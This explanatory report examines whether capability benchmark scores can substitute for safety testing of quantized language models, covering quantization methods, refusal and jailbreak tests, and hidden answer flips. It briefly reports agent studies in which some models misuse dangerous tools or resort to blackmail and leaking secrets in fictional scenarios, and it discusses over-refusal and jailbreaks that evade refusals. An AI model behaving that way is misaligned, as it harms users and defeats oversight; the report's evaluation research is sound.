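# Capability benchmarks as a proxy for safety in compressed language models

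## Compression, capability scores and safety tests

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Almost all of its size comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which developers usually publish at 16 bits each. At that precision, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight billion weights, takes up 15 GiB. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) gives a size of 326 GB for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. That was more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. Compression produces a smaller copy that fits on cheaper hardware. The copy often generates text faster too, because much of the work is moving weights out of memory.

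Quantization is the form of compression with the most safety evidence. It rounds a model's weights so that each one is stored in fewer bits. Here, the "original" is the full-precision model, and a "build" is a compressed copy made with one method at one precision. People usually quantize a language model after training, because training with the rounding already in place costs too much for most large models.

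### Rounding a group of weights

Four bits can distinguish sixteen levels. A simple 4-bit format stores an integer from −8 to 7 for each weight, and one scale for a whole group of weights: the size of the step between neighbouring levels. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the rule as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

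where $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ the step. Take a group of five weights: 0.42, −0.80, 0.07, 0.31 and −0.16. The largest in magnitude is 0.80, so the step is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10.

| Weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.01 |
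| −0.16 | −1.6 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.04 |

The error here can't exceed half a step, 0.05, but it is proportionally larger for small weights, and 0.07 becomes 0.10. The largest weight in a group sets the step for the whole group. If the second weight had been −1.60, the step would have doubled to 0.20 and 0.07 would have rounded to zero. Real formats therefore use small groups, often of 32 weights. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the usual approximation for the variance of the error, $\Delta^2/12$, where $\Delta$ is the step. Each additional bit cuts this variance to about a quarter.

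The scale also takes up space. In a group of 32 weights, the integers take up 128 bits and a 16-bit scale brings the total to 144, or 4.5 bits per weight. Some formats also store an offset, so that the sixteen levels run from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. This would shrink the step for the five weights above to about 0.081. In a group of 32, the offset adds another half bit per weight.

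### How the common formats choose their values

A layer of the network multiplies its weights by incoming numbers, called activations, and adds up the products. The effect of rounding on the layer's output therefore depends on the inputs. In the example, the errors sum to 0.04 if all five inputs are 1, but to 0.40 if the last input is 10 and the others are 1.

Plain round-to-nearest ignores this. It sends each weight to the closest level, as in the table, and needs nothing but the weights.

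GPTQ looks at the inputs. Frantar and colleagues run a small amount of calibration text through the model, record the inputs $X$ that reach each layer, and search for rounded weights $\widehat{W}$ that keep the layer's output close to what it was, by minimising

$$\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert_2^2 .$$

GPTQ rounds the weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the new error as possible. Suppose two inputs nearly always have the same value, and rounding lowers the first input's weight by 0.02. GPTQ then raises the second input's weight by about 0.02 before rounding it. It calculates each correction using the inverse of the matrix $2XX^\top$, which describes how the inputs vary together. For calibration, Frantar and colleagues used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of web pages.

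AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the weights that multiply large inputs. It multiplies those weights by a factor $s$ greater than 1 before rounding and divides the matching inputs by $s$, which keeps the product the same but shrinks the rounding error. In the example, with $s = 2$, the last weight becomes −0.32, rounds to −0.30, and counts as −0.15 after the division. The error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the step does not change because −0.80 is still the largest weight in the group. Too large a factor would widen the step and increase the error in the other weights. Lin and colleagues therefore set $s$ to the average size of each input raised to a power between 0 and 1, then try a range of powers and keep the one that changes the layer's output least. AWQ, too, needs calibration text, a small sample of pre-training data, but only to measure those averages and choose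 the power.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. GGUF builds form a ladder, with names in which the digit gives the nominal number of bits. According to the format descriptions of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly published models, Q8_0 is round-to-nearest in blocks of 32 weights with one scale per block. Names with a K refer to a nested design. In Q4_K, for instance, a super-block of 256 weights contains eight blocks of 32, and each block has its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit minimum. A final S, M or L marks a small, medium or large variant. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool gives these sizes for Llama-3.1-8B:

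| File | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) |
|---|---:|---:|
| F16 (original) | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 |

The lower quantization levels use more bits per weight than their names suggest. Q2_K nominally uses 2.625 bits per weight, but by default the converter mixes quantization types and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

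Calibration text is optional for these GGUF builds. A user can run text through the original model to compute an importance matrix, which estimates how much an error in each weight would matter, for the converter to use. llama.cpp's developers highly recommend this step, but the basic command omits it, so two files both labelled Q4_K_M can hold different rounded values. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind a family of open models, also documents a hybrid in which the user applies AWQ's scaling and then converts the result to GGUF. Round-to-nearest uses no calibration text, GPTQ and AWQ always use some, and a GGUF build may have used some or none. Many studies identify builds only by their number type, such as INT8 or INT4 (8-bit or 4-bit integers) or W4A16 (4-bit weights with 16-bit activations).

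Other ways of saving memory come up less often in the safety literature. Pruning removes weights, or whole layers, from a model. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Key-value cache quantization rounds the numbers a model stores about earlier tokens while it generates text. For the 175-billion-weight model OPT, this cache takes up about 9 GB at 2,048 tokens.

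### Capability scores

A capability score is any measure of how well a model does its tasks. The most familiar is accuracy on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. An evaluator can have the model write a reply and extract the chosen letter, or can compute the probability that the model assigns to each option and take the most probable as its answer. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) calls the second method log-likelihood ranking and distinguishes it from free-form generation, in which the model has to write a whole reply. Mathematics problems and programming tasks usually use free-form generation, and the evaluator checks the final number or runs the code.

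Perplexity needs no questions. Its input is ordinary running text, often the Wikipedia articles in the WikiText-2 collection, and it measures how well the model predicts each next token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. The guide to llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool warns against comparing perplexity between different models, especially when they split text into tokens differently. A build normally splits text exactly as its original does, so this concern mostly does not apply here. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure, compares the build's probabilities for every possible next token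 with the original's.

BERTScore and ROUGE-L compare the model's reply with a reference answer written beforehand. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the reference "The capital of France is Paris" and the reply "Paris is the capital of France", that sequence is "the capital of France", which is four of the six words in each text and gives a score of 0.67. BERTScore uses a separate language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, pairs every token with its closest match in the other text, and averages the similarities. It would give the two sentences about Paris a higher score than ROUGE-L does.

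### Safety tests and their labels

A safety property is a behaviour that is meant to hold whatever the task. Studies of compression most often test refusal. The evaluator sends the model harmful requests from a collection such as AdvBench or SORRY-Bench, then measures the share it declines (the refusal rate) and the share it fulfils (the attack success rate). Some requests are plain. Others are jailbreaks, which are disguised or padded to get past a refusal, for example with a string of odd-looking words that a search program has tuned. A safer model has a higher refusal rate and a lower attack success rate. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a useless reply.

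A model can also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. XSTest measures this with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a stalled computer process. The score is the share of these questions that the model refuses. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AdvBench and the worst possible score on XSTest.

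BBQ tests for social bias. In a typical item, the model reads about an old man and a young man, with no information about their skills, and must answer which of them struggles with computers. The correct answer is that this cannot be determined from the text, and choosing the old man counts as a stereotyped answer. Companion items include the missing information, which the model should use.

TruthfulQA contains questions that some people get wrong because of common false beliefs, for instance about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It has a multiple-choice version and one in which the model writes its own answer. Studies classify it differently. Kurt averages it with mathematics and general knowledge as one of five performance benchmarks, while *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) counts it as a safety outcome. Readers therefore need to check which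 benchmarks a study uses to know what it means by "safety".

Multiple-choice tests can be scored automatically, but free-form replies need a label. The easiest way to label them is with a keyword rule, which searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry" and counts a match as a refusal. The rule is fast and gives the same result every time, but it checks only for those phrases. It would count a reply that apologises and then supplies the instructions as a refusal, and would count a polite refusal in unusual words as compliance.

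Most recent studies use a second language model as the judge. The judge receives the request, the reply and written criteria, and returns a label. Kadadekar has Google's Gemma 3 12B label replies as refusal or compliance, truthful or untruthful, and biased or unbiased. He also counts refusals by keyword and has a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items.

A two-way label has no category for gibberish, which heavily compressed models sometimes produce. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, hired five linguists to label replies and gave them four options: safe, unsafe, ambiguous, and error, the last for nonsensical or repetitive replies. If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, fulfils 10 and produces gibberish for the other 10, its attack success rate is 10% or 20%, depending on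 whether the gibberish counts as compliance. The team found 92% agreement between its model judge and the linguists. Agreement among the linguists themselves was 0.623 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Percentage points and relative change

After labelling the replies, researchers compare the build's rate with the original's on the same prompts. The difference in percentage points is the shift. A prompt on which the two models' replies get different labels is a flip, and flips in opposite directions cancel out in the shift. Agnihotri and colleagues use 300 prompts for their main tests, so one reply changes a rate by a third of a percentage point.

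Relative change, the difference divided by the starting value, can make the same event look large or small. Suppose a model fulfils every request it doesn't refuse, and its refusal rate falls from 90% to 81%. Attack success then rises from 10% to 19%. Both rates change by 9 percentage points, but in relative terms refusal falls by 10% and attack success rises by 90%.

Studies of compression report both percentage-point differences and relative changes, sometimes side by side. In one table, Kharinaev and colleagues show that a 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies less often than the original, by 0.571 percentage points on one set of prompts and 3.561 on a harder set. The next column gives the relative increase from the first gap to the second, +523.24%, though the gap grew by only about three percentage points. All three columns share a heading with a percent sign.

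A proxy rule lets a developer treat a build as safe without running any safety tests if the build scores about as well as its original on capability measures.

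## The argument from preserved accuracy and who relies on it

The reasoning behind the proxy rule runs as follows:

1. The original model went through safety tests and passed.
2. Compression changes the model's weights only slightly.
3. The build scores about as well as the original on capability tests, which shows that the change did not matter.
4. Therefore the build is safe, and nobody needs to repeat the safety tests.

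A developer can easily check most of this argument. The original model's safety results are already recorded, rounding error can be calculated, and a benchmark run gives the compressed model's score. The argument is weakest where it infers from an unchanged score that the change "did not matter". Capability benchmarks consist of harmless tasks, mostly with a right answer, but the conclusion is about harmful requests, loaded questions and other prompts that those benchmarks leave out.

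Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, describes this as ordinary practice. He writes that developers evaluate a model at full precision, "the compressed build inherits the evaluation", and people rarely check again. Ferrara, who studies bias and safety in language models at the University of Southern California, gives no count of developers who work this way, so his description is an expert's impression.

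### Three strengths of the rule

In the strongest version of the argument, a developer relies on the capability score instead of safety tests. A more cautious developer runs safety tests only on builds that lost accuracy and ships the rest without them. In the most modest version, the developer uses the score to rank builds, expecting higher-scoring ones to be safer, and tests the lowest-scoring ones first.

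Suppose a developer makes four builds of one model, at 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. The 2-bit build loses a lot of accuracy but still refuses harmful requests. The 4-bit build stays within half a point of the original model's accuracy but no longer refuses some harmful requests. The 4-bit build has a hidden failure, in which the capability score holds while a safety property gets materially worse.

A developer who uses the benchmark score in place of safety tests discards the 2-bit build and ships the 4-bit one. A developer who uses the score to screen builds for safety testing tests only the 2-bit build and still ships the 4-bit one, so screening gives no protection against failures that don't lower the score. A developer who uses the score to rank builds for testing starts with the 2-bit build, then tests the 4-bit build and finds the problem if there is time for a second test. A bad ranking only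 causes delay, as long as every build is eventually tested.

### The case for trusting the score

The changes are small, at least at 8 bits. With one scale per group, the 8-bit step is 1/128 of the largest weight in the group, so rounding normally moves a weight by no more than 1/256 of that largest weight, about 0.4%. At 4 bits the limit is 1/16, or 6.25%. GPTQ and AWQ choose quantized values that keep each layer's output close to the original.

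Round-to-nearest also doesn't target any particular behaviour. The same weights produce a model's algebra and its refusals, so one might reasonably expect errors large enough to disturb refusals to disturb algebra too, which a capability test would detect. But errors spread evenly across the weights need not affect every behaviour equally. If a model only slightly favoured refusing, a shift that leaves a confident algebra answer unchanged can still change its reply.

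Developers can also point to a good record of near-lossless compression. In October 2024, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues at Red Hat, a software company that publishes quantized models, reported more than half a million evaluations of Llama 3.1. They compressed the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights in three ways: 8-bit integers, 8-bit floating-point numbers, and 4-bit integer weights with 16-bit activations. Their main measure was "accuracy recovery", the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. If the original averages 70 and the compressed model averages 69.3, recovery is 99%.

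| Test | What the builds did |
|---|---|
| Older set of six benchmarks (mathematics, knowledge, language, TruthfulQA) | All recovered over 99% of the average score |
| Newer, harder set of six (expert knowledge, advanced mathematics, following instructions) | Close to 99% on average, none below 96% |
| Writing code | 99.9% at 8 bits, 98.9% at 4 bits |
| Open-ended chat, 500 prompts scored by a model judge | 95% confidence intervals overlapped with the original's |

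The newer set is the better check because the team had tuned its quantization settings on the older one. On two of the newer benchmarks, even the original 8-billion-weight model scored close to guessing, so the recovery figure meant little there. The team also compared the builds' replies with the originals', using ROUGE-L and BERTScore among other measures. Builds of the larger models stayed close to the originals' wording, while the 8-billion-weight builds varied more but kept the main meaning.

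None of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark on the list that some researchers count as a safety test, and Red Hat averages its score with those for mathematics and general knowledge. Red Hat's claims are about accuracy and the quality of replies, so a reader who takes 99% recovery as a safety clearance is drawing a conclusion the company did not state. The results are strong evidence that careful 8-bit and 4-bit compression preserves capability.

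### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A defender of the rule can also argue statistically that if more capable models tend to be safer, a preserved capability score should be evidence of preserved safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this is true. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, put them on a common scale, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. It captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its overall capability score. They then correlated that score with the models' results on a range of safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 would mean the two measures rank the models identically.

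| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common false beliefs | 0.81 |
| BBQ, with the missing information supplied | Using the facts given about a person | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous items | Not guessing from a stereotype | −0.37 |
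| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, but resistance to jailbreaks did not, and it is much nearer to what someone using capability as a proxy for safety needs to know.

Ren and colleagues also treated a high correlation with capability as a defect in a safety benchmark, which counts against the rule. They called presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing." If TruthfulQA correlates with capability because it measures little that is specific to safety, then a build that keeps its TruthfulQA score has passed another capability test.

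Later work on newer models has mostly refined these findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were the exceptions. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones, and a general capability score does not describe this trade-off. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result developers report, behaved more like scores on reasoning tests than scores on other bias tests. On BBQ, a model can miss the correct answer "cannot be determined" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly.

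*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed the answers of 134 models to eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities behind them. One was strictness in refusing, which had a correlation of 0.01 with the ability behind TruthfulQA. So even if one accepts TruthfulQA as a safety test, a good score on it is almost no help in predicting how strictly a model refuses.

Studies of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also find a weak link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of chat quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest tendencies to misuse dangerous tools. Claude 4 Sonnet was also rated highly, but its tendency was much weaker.

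### Differences between models and changes within one

Even a near-perfect correlation between accuracy and safety across models would not show that a model that keeps its accuracy after compression also keeps its safety. The correlation describes differences between models, while the proxy rule is about a change within one model. Similarly, taller adults weigh more on average, but a man whose height has not changed since last year may have lost ten kilograms.

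A simple linear relation shows where the gap lies. Let $C$ be a model's capability, $S$ its safety score, and $u$ everything else that affects safety, such as the amount of refusal training its developer did:

$$S = a + bC + u.$$

When someone compresses the model, the change in safety is

$$\Delta S = b\,\Delta C + \Delta u.$$

If the capability score holds, $\Delta C$ is close to zero, so the first term is negligible even if $b$ is large, and the change in safety is approximately $\Delta u$. A comparison of different original models can estimate $b$, but it gives no information about $\Delta u$ because it doesn't compare any compressed build with its original.

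Ren and colleagues give an example of a measure whose meaning changes in just this way. The Brier score grades a model's stated confidence against its results, with lower scores being better, and it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{refinement}},$$

where $c$ is the confidence and $p$ the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Take a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is 0.09. Another model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, which gives 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole gap between them comes from accuracy. Now suppose a build of the first model is still right 90% of the time but has become 99% confident. Its Brier score rises from 0.09 to about 0.098, and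 all of that rise is overconfidence. Among the language models that Ren and colleagues compared, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. Within a single model, the same score can pick up a fault that accuracy misses.

Comparing related models is a little closer to comparing a compressed build with its original. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured general knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks in 41 models. For 40 of them, they also measured how often the model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Across all the models, knowledge correlated with jailbreak resistance at 0.34. Among models from the same developer, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging 0.26 for jailbreaks and −0.14 for blackmail and leaking. These averages are rough because most developers had only a few models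 in the study.

In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Newer releases are not consistently safer than older ones either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. Five were safer than their predecessors and four were less safe. The two clearest declines in safety were 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and 14.9 in the GPT family.

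A defender of the rule could fairly reply that each of those models went through its own training, whereas a build gets no new training, so there is much less reason for $u$ to change. That may well be right, but this reply relies on the earlier claim that rounding is a small change, not on the correlation. Only tests that compare builds with their originals can show whether the change is small enough.

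### Ceilings on ability and dispositions

A capability test is direct evidence about risks that depend on what a model knows. A model cannot guide someone through making a pathogen if it lacks the knowledge. WMDP measures this sort of knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. If a compressed model answers no more of them correctly than the original did, there is good reason to think it has no more of the knowledge. The test therefore gives an upper limit on how much the model could help a malicious user, however readily it complies.

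Under the ceiling argument, unlike the proxy rule, a lower score is reassuring, because a compressed model that keeps the original's score also keeps its dangerous abilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that evaluators may judge OpenAI's GPT-5 less safe than its GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce a weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. But a low score from the original model may reflect training to suppress such knowledge rather than ignorance. Compression might weaken that suppression, so the developer has to test the compressed model itself on weapons questions and can't rely on a preserved score in school mathematics.

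Refusal is a disposition, a matter of what a model does with its abilities, and a capability score measures only the abilities. Ren and colleagues noticed a similar split in their results. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, rose with capability, while sycophancy, a behavioural tendency, got worse. They warned against relying on the distinction without measurements, and it is not sharp, since a model needs some ability to see that a disguised request is harmful.

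The two kinds of risk also interact. Suppose the original model can write working malware but refuses to. A compressed model that has lost only the refusal will produce working malware, while one that has also lost the skill will produce broken malware. A lost refusal therefore does the most harm when accuracy is preserved, which is also when the proxy rule doesn't require a test for it.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code of Practice

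The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a provision that resembles the proxy rule. It lets a provider skip certain duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provision is in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice those from a small number of providers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

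A model can serve as the reference for the comparison if it has been through the chapter's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can qualify without that assessment. In both cases the provider must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. So the Code does not always require the original model to have passed safety tests, as the proxy rule assumes it has.

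The provider then has to show three things for each systemic risk:

- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to come about than with the reference model.
- The new model's scores on relevant, light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
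- It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, safety mitigations and the like that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

The benchmark condition sets a maximum score. A build that had lost half its accuracy would easily meet it, though the proxy rule would reject that build for its lower scores. A maximum makes sense given the risks the chapter specifies, which include help with weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. High benchmark scores, which quantization teams work to preserve, therefore don't count in a build's favor under this condition.

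The last condition covers dispositions, since "propensities" and "safety mitigations" include refusal. It refers to *known* differences, and a provider that never tested a build's refusals might not know of any. Other parts of the text limit this loophole. The provider must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and published evidence that compression can weaken refusals would arguably count as reasonable grounds for concern.

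The exemptions are narrower than the name suggests. A provider with a similarly safe or safer model need not:

- bring in independent external evaluators before release;
- give external evaluators free access to the model after release;
- update its report to the AI Office every six months, if the model has this status for every systemic risk identified;
- publish a summary of that report.

The provider still has to do its own risk assessment, including model evaluations, though it can reuse earlier parts that remain appropriate. It also has to write the report and justify the claim of similar safety in it. The strongest form of the proxy rule would remove the developer's own safety tests, and the Code does not permit that.

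The chapter never mentions quantization. Its glossary says that one model may have many versions, such as fine-tuned versions or versions with different tools or mitigations, and that comparisons of this kind are between single versions. A quantized version would seem to fit, so a provider could try to use its own full-precision model as the reference. For risk assessment in general, however, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including any in wide use. A provider that serves most of its customers a quantized version therefore can't exclude that version from the assessment.

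The Code applies much less to the builds that most quantization research examines. It binds only providers that sign it, and people who compress small open models and upload the files have not signed. Meta and Alibaba, whose Llama and Qwen models appear throughout that research, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

### Ferrara's policy argument

Ferrara argues that the AI Act and California's SB 53 leave a gap because they increasingly rely on documented evaluations, and an evaluation is valid only for the file the evaluator ran. A developer may test a model at full precision and ship a version several times smaller, so a certificate that omits the precision may describe a model that no user has.

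He adds that a build's label is a poor guide to how compressed it is. In the builds he examined, labels understated the compression by a factor of three to 14. In llama.cpp's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, the label overstates the compression, but by much less, with a nominal 2-bit file using 3.16 bits per weight. So "4-bit" on a certificate would not be enough to identify a build.

Ferrara's second concern is that developers will use the standard short tests if a regulation requires a safety evaluation without specifying its content. In his measurements, compressed models passed those tests but still produced unprompted stereotypes in longer, open-ended answers.

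He also doubts that better compression will solve the problem by itself, because quantization methods use calibration text chosen to preserve capability, and nothing in the procedure rewards fairness. This reason cannot apply to round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration text. Even GPTQ optimizes only for matching the original model's layer outputs, not for capability. The behavior it preserves depends on the calibration sample, and a small sample of web text may include few or no harmful requests.

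Ferrara credits quantization with bringing capable models to people who cannot rent a data centre, and he does not oppose it. He asks that developers re-evaluate quantized builds for bias in open-ended answers, that evaluators always record the precision and configuration of the model they test, and that any test suite used for certification include long open-ended answers in more than one language. Recording the configuration would be the easiest of these to adopt. The EU Code already requires a provider's report to describe the versions it puts on the market and how their risks differ, and each description could include the quantization method and the bits per weight.

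## What an average score hides

The proxy rule takes a level benchmark score as a sign that compression changed nothing important. But a benchmark score is an average, and it stays level whenever gains and losses are equal. Suppose an original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. In its build, 60 of those correct answers become wrong and 60 of the wrong ones become right:

| | Build right | Build wrong | Total |
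|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The original and compressed models both score 70%, but 120 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The compressed model may also give different wrong answers to some of the 240 questions that both models miss.

With $G$ gains and $L$ losses among $N$ questions,

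$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G-L}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{G+L}{N}.$$

A large fall in accuracy means that many answers have flipped between right and wrong, but many can also flip while the score stays level. If a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions before and after compression, as many as 300 answers could have become wrong while 300 became right, a flip rate of 60%. Fewer flips can cancel out as the score approaches 100%. A model that gets 980 of the 1,000 questions right has only 20 wrong answers to correct, so at most 40 answers can flip while its score stays level. The same arithmetic applies to refusal rates.

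### Flips on capability benchmarks

The term "flips" comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which counts only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise its figures by 20–40% on multiple-choice tests.

The team, at Microsoft Research, worked mostly with the chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi, which have between 6 and 70 billion weights, and applied six quantization schemes. On seven question-answering benchmarks, most builds stayed within one percentage point of the original's accuracy, while flips reached 13.6%. These are some of the MMLU results, with the change in accuracy in points first and the flip rate second:

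| Build | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Yi-34B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.08 / 0.60% | −0.01 / 0.26% | +0.03 / 1.05% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 / 4.15% | −0.55 / 3.32% | +0.05 / 2.51% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.62 / 7.50% | −0.76 / 4.05% | −0.68 / 4.47% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.58 / 8.26% | −0.45 / 4.26% | −1.71 / 7.05% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 / 10.65% | −0.78 / 5.65% | −1.57 / 7.44% |

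The two 8-bit schemes have nearly the same accuracy, but the builds made with bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library, flipped between two and thirteen times as many answers as the GPTQ builds. In a few cases, answers flipped but the score did not change at all. A 4-bit build of Llama-2-7B had exactly the same score as the original on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but flipped on 6.1% of the questions. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, an 8-bit build of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5%, the same as the original, but flipped on 12.4% of them.

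The flips balance oddly well, given that a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to any of three others, only one of which is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the "top margin", the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.76 on MMLU questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong, so a small disturbance changed its wrong answers more easily. In the 4-bit bitsandbytes build, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 32 of 632 right answers and 49 of 368 wrong ones. The published flip rate implies that about 24 of those 49 became correct, more than the one in three expected by chance, so the net loss was only eight questions.

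Changes can cancel out in perplexity in the same way, because it averages the log-probabilities of individual tokens. A compressed model can assign higher probabilities than the original to some tokens and lower probabilities to others, and end up with the same average. To show this, Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B. At one noise level, perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens in a Wikipedia sample that matched the model's first choice fell from 61.3% to 42.5%. They caution that real quantization may not behave like this noise.

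Every difference between the two models' probabilities adds to the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so differences do not cancel out. On MMLU, KL divergence ranked the builds almost exactly as the flip rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures alongside accuracy.

A flip shows that a build behaves differently, but not necessarily worse. The team also had GPT-4 grade replies in 80 two-turn conversations. All six builds of Llama-2-70B scored below the original's 7.43 out of 10, with the lowest at 6.80. But two builds of Llama-2-13B scored about 0.3 points above their original, which the team attributes to noise in the grading.

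Newer models show similar turnover in the facts they recall. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested 11 quantization and pruning methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. One benchmark, PopQA, asks factual questions about both well-known and obscure subjects. Mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ or removing 5% of the layers, made 22% to 35% of the previously right answers wrong, even though standard metrics suggested little damage. The compressed models often remained confident in the new wrong answers, with a median confidence of about 0.4 to 0.6.

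With 5% of their layers removed, models lost 38–40% of their correct answers about subjects of high or medium popularity, compared with 19% of those about the least popular. The pattern was less consistent on a second benchmark, so popularity does not reliably predict which answers a compressed model will lose.

### Bias scores that cancel across replies and groups

Safety scores are also averages, and *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) warned that a single score can hide changes that differ between protected groups and dialects. It recommended evaluating each group and dialect separately.

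Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran the largest test of whether an average score hides changes in individual answers, in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They made 50 quantized versions of ten models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and compared each version's replies with its original's, reply by reply, on 13 bias datasets. In cases where the overall bias score showed no statistically significant change, 21% of replies on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations, switched between biased and unbiased. This was the highest rate among the 13 datasets. The rate was 13–14% on BBQ and on a test of word associations.

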